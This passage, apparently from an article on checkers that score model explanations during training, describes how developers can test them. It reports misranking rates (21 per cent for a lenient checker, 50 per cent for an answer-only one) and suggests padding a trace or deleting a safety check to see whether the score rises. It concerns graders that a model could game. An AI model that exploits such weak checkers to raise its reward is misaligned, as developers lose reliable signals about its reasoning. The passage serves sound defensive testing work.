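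Developers can test any checker before using it to train a model. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each checker pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew, and counted how often it ranked the worse one higher. The lenient checker did so in 21 per cent of pairs and the answer-only checker in 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. For legal or medical traces, where no program can compute the true score, a developer could take a trace that experts accept, add five true but useless sentences or delete a necessary safety check, and see whether the checker's score rises.
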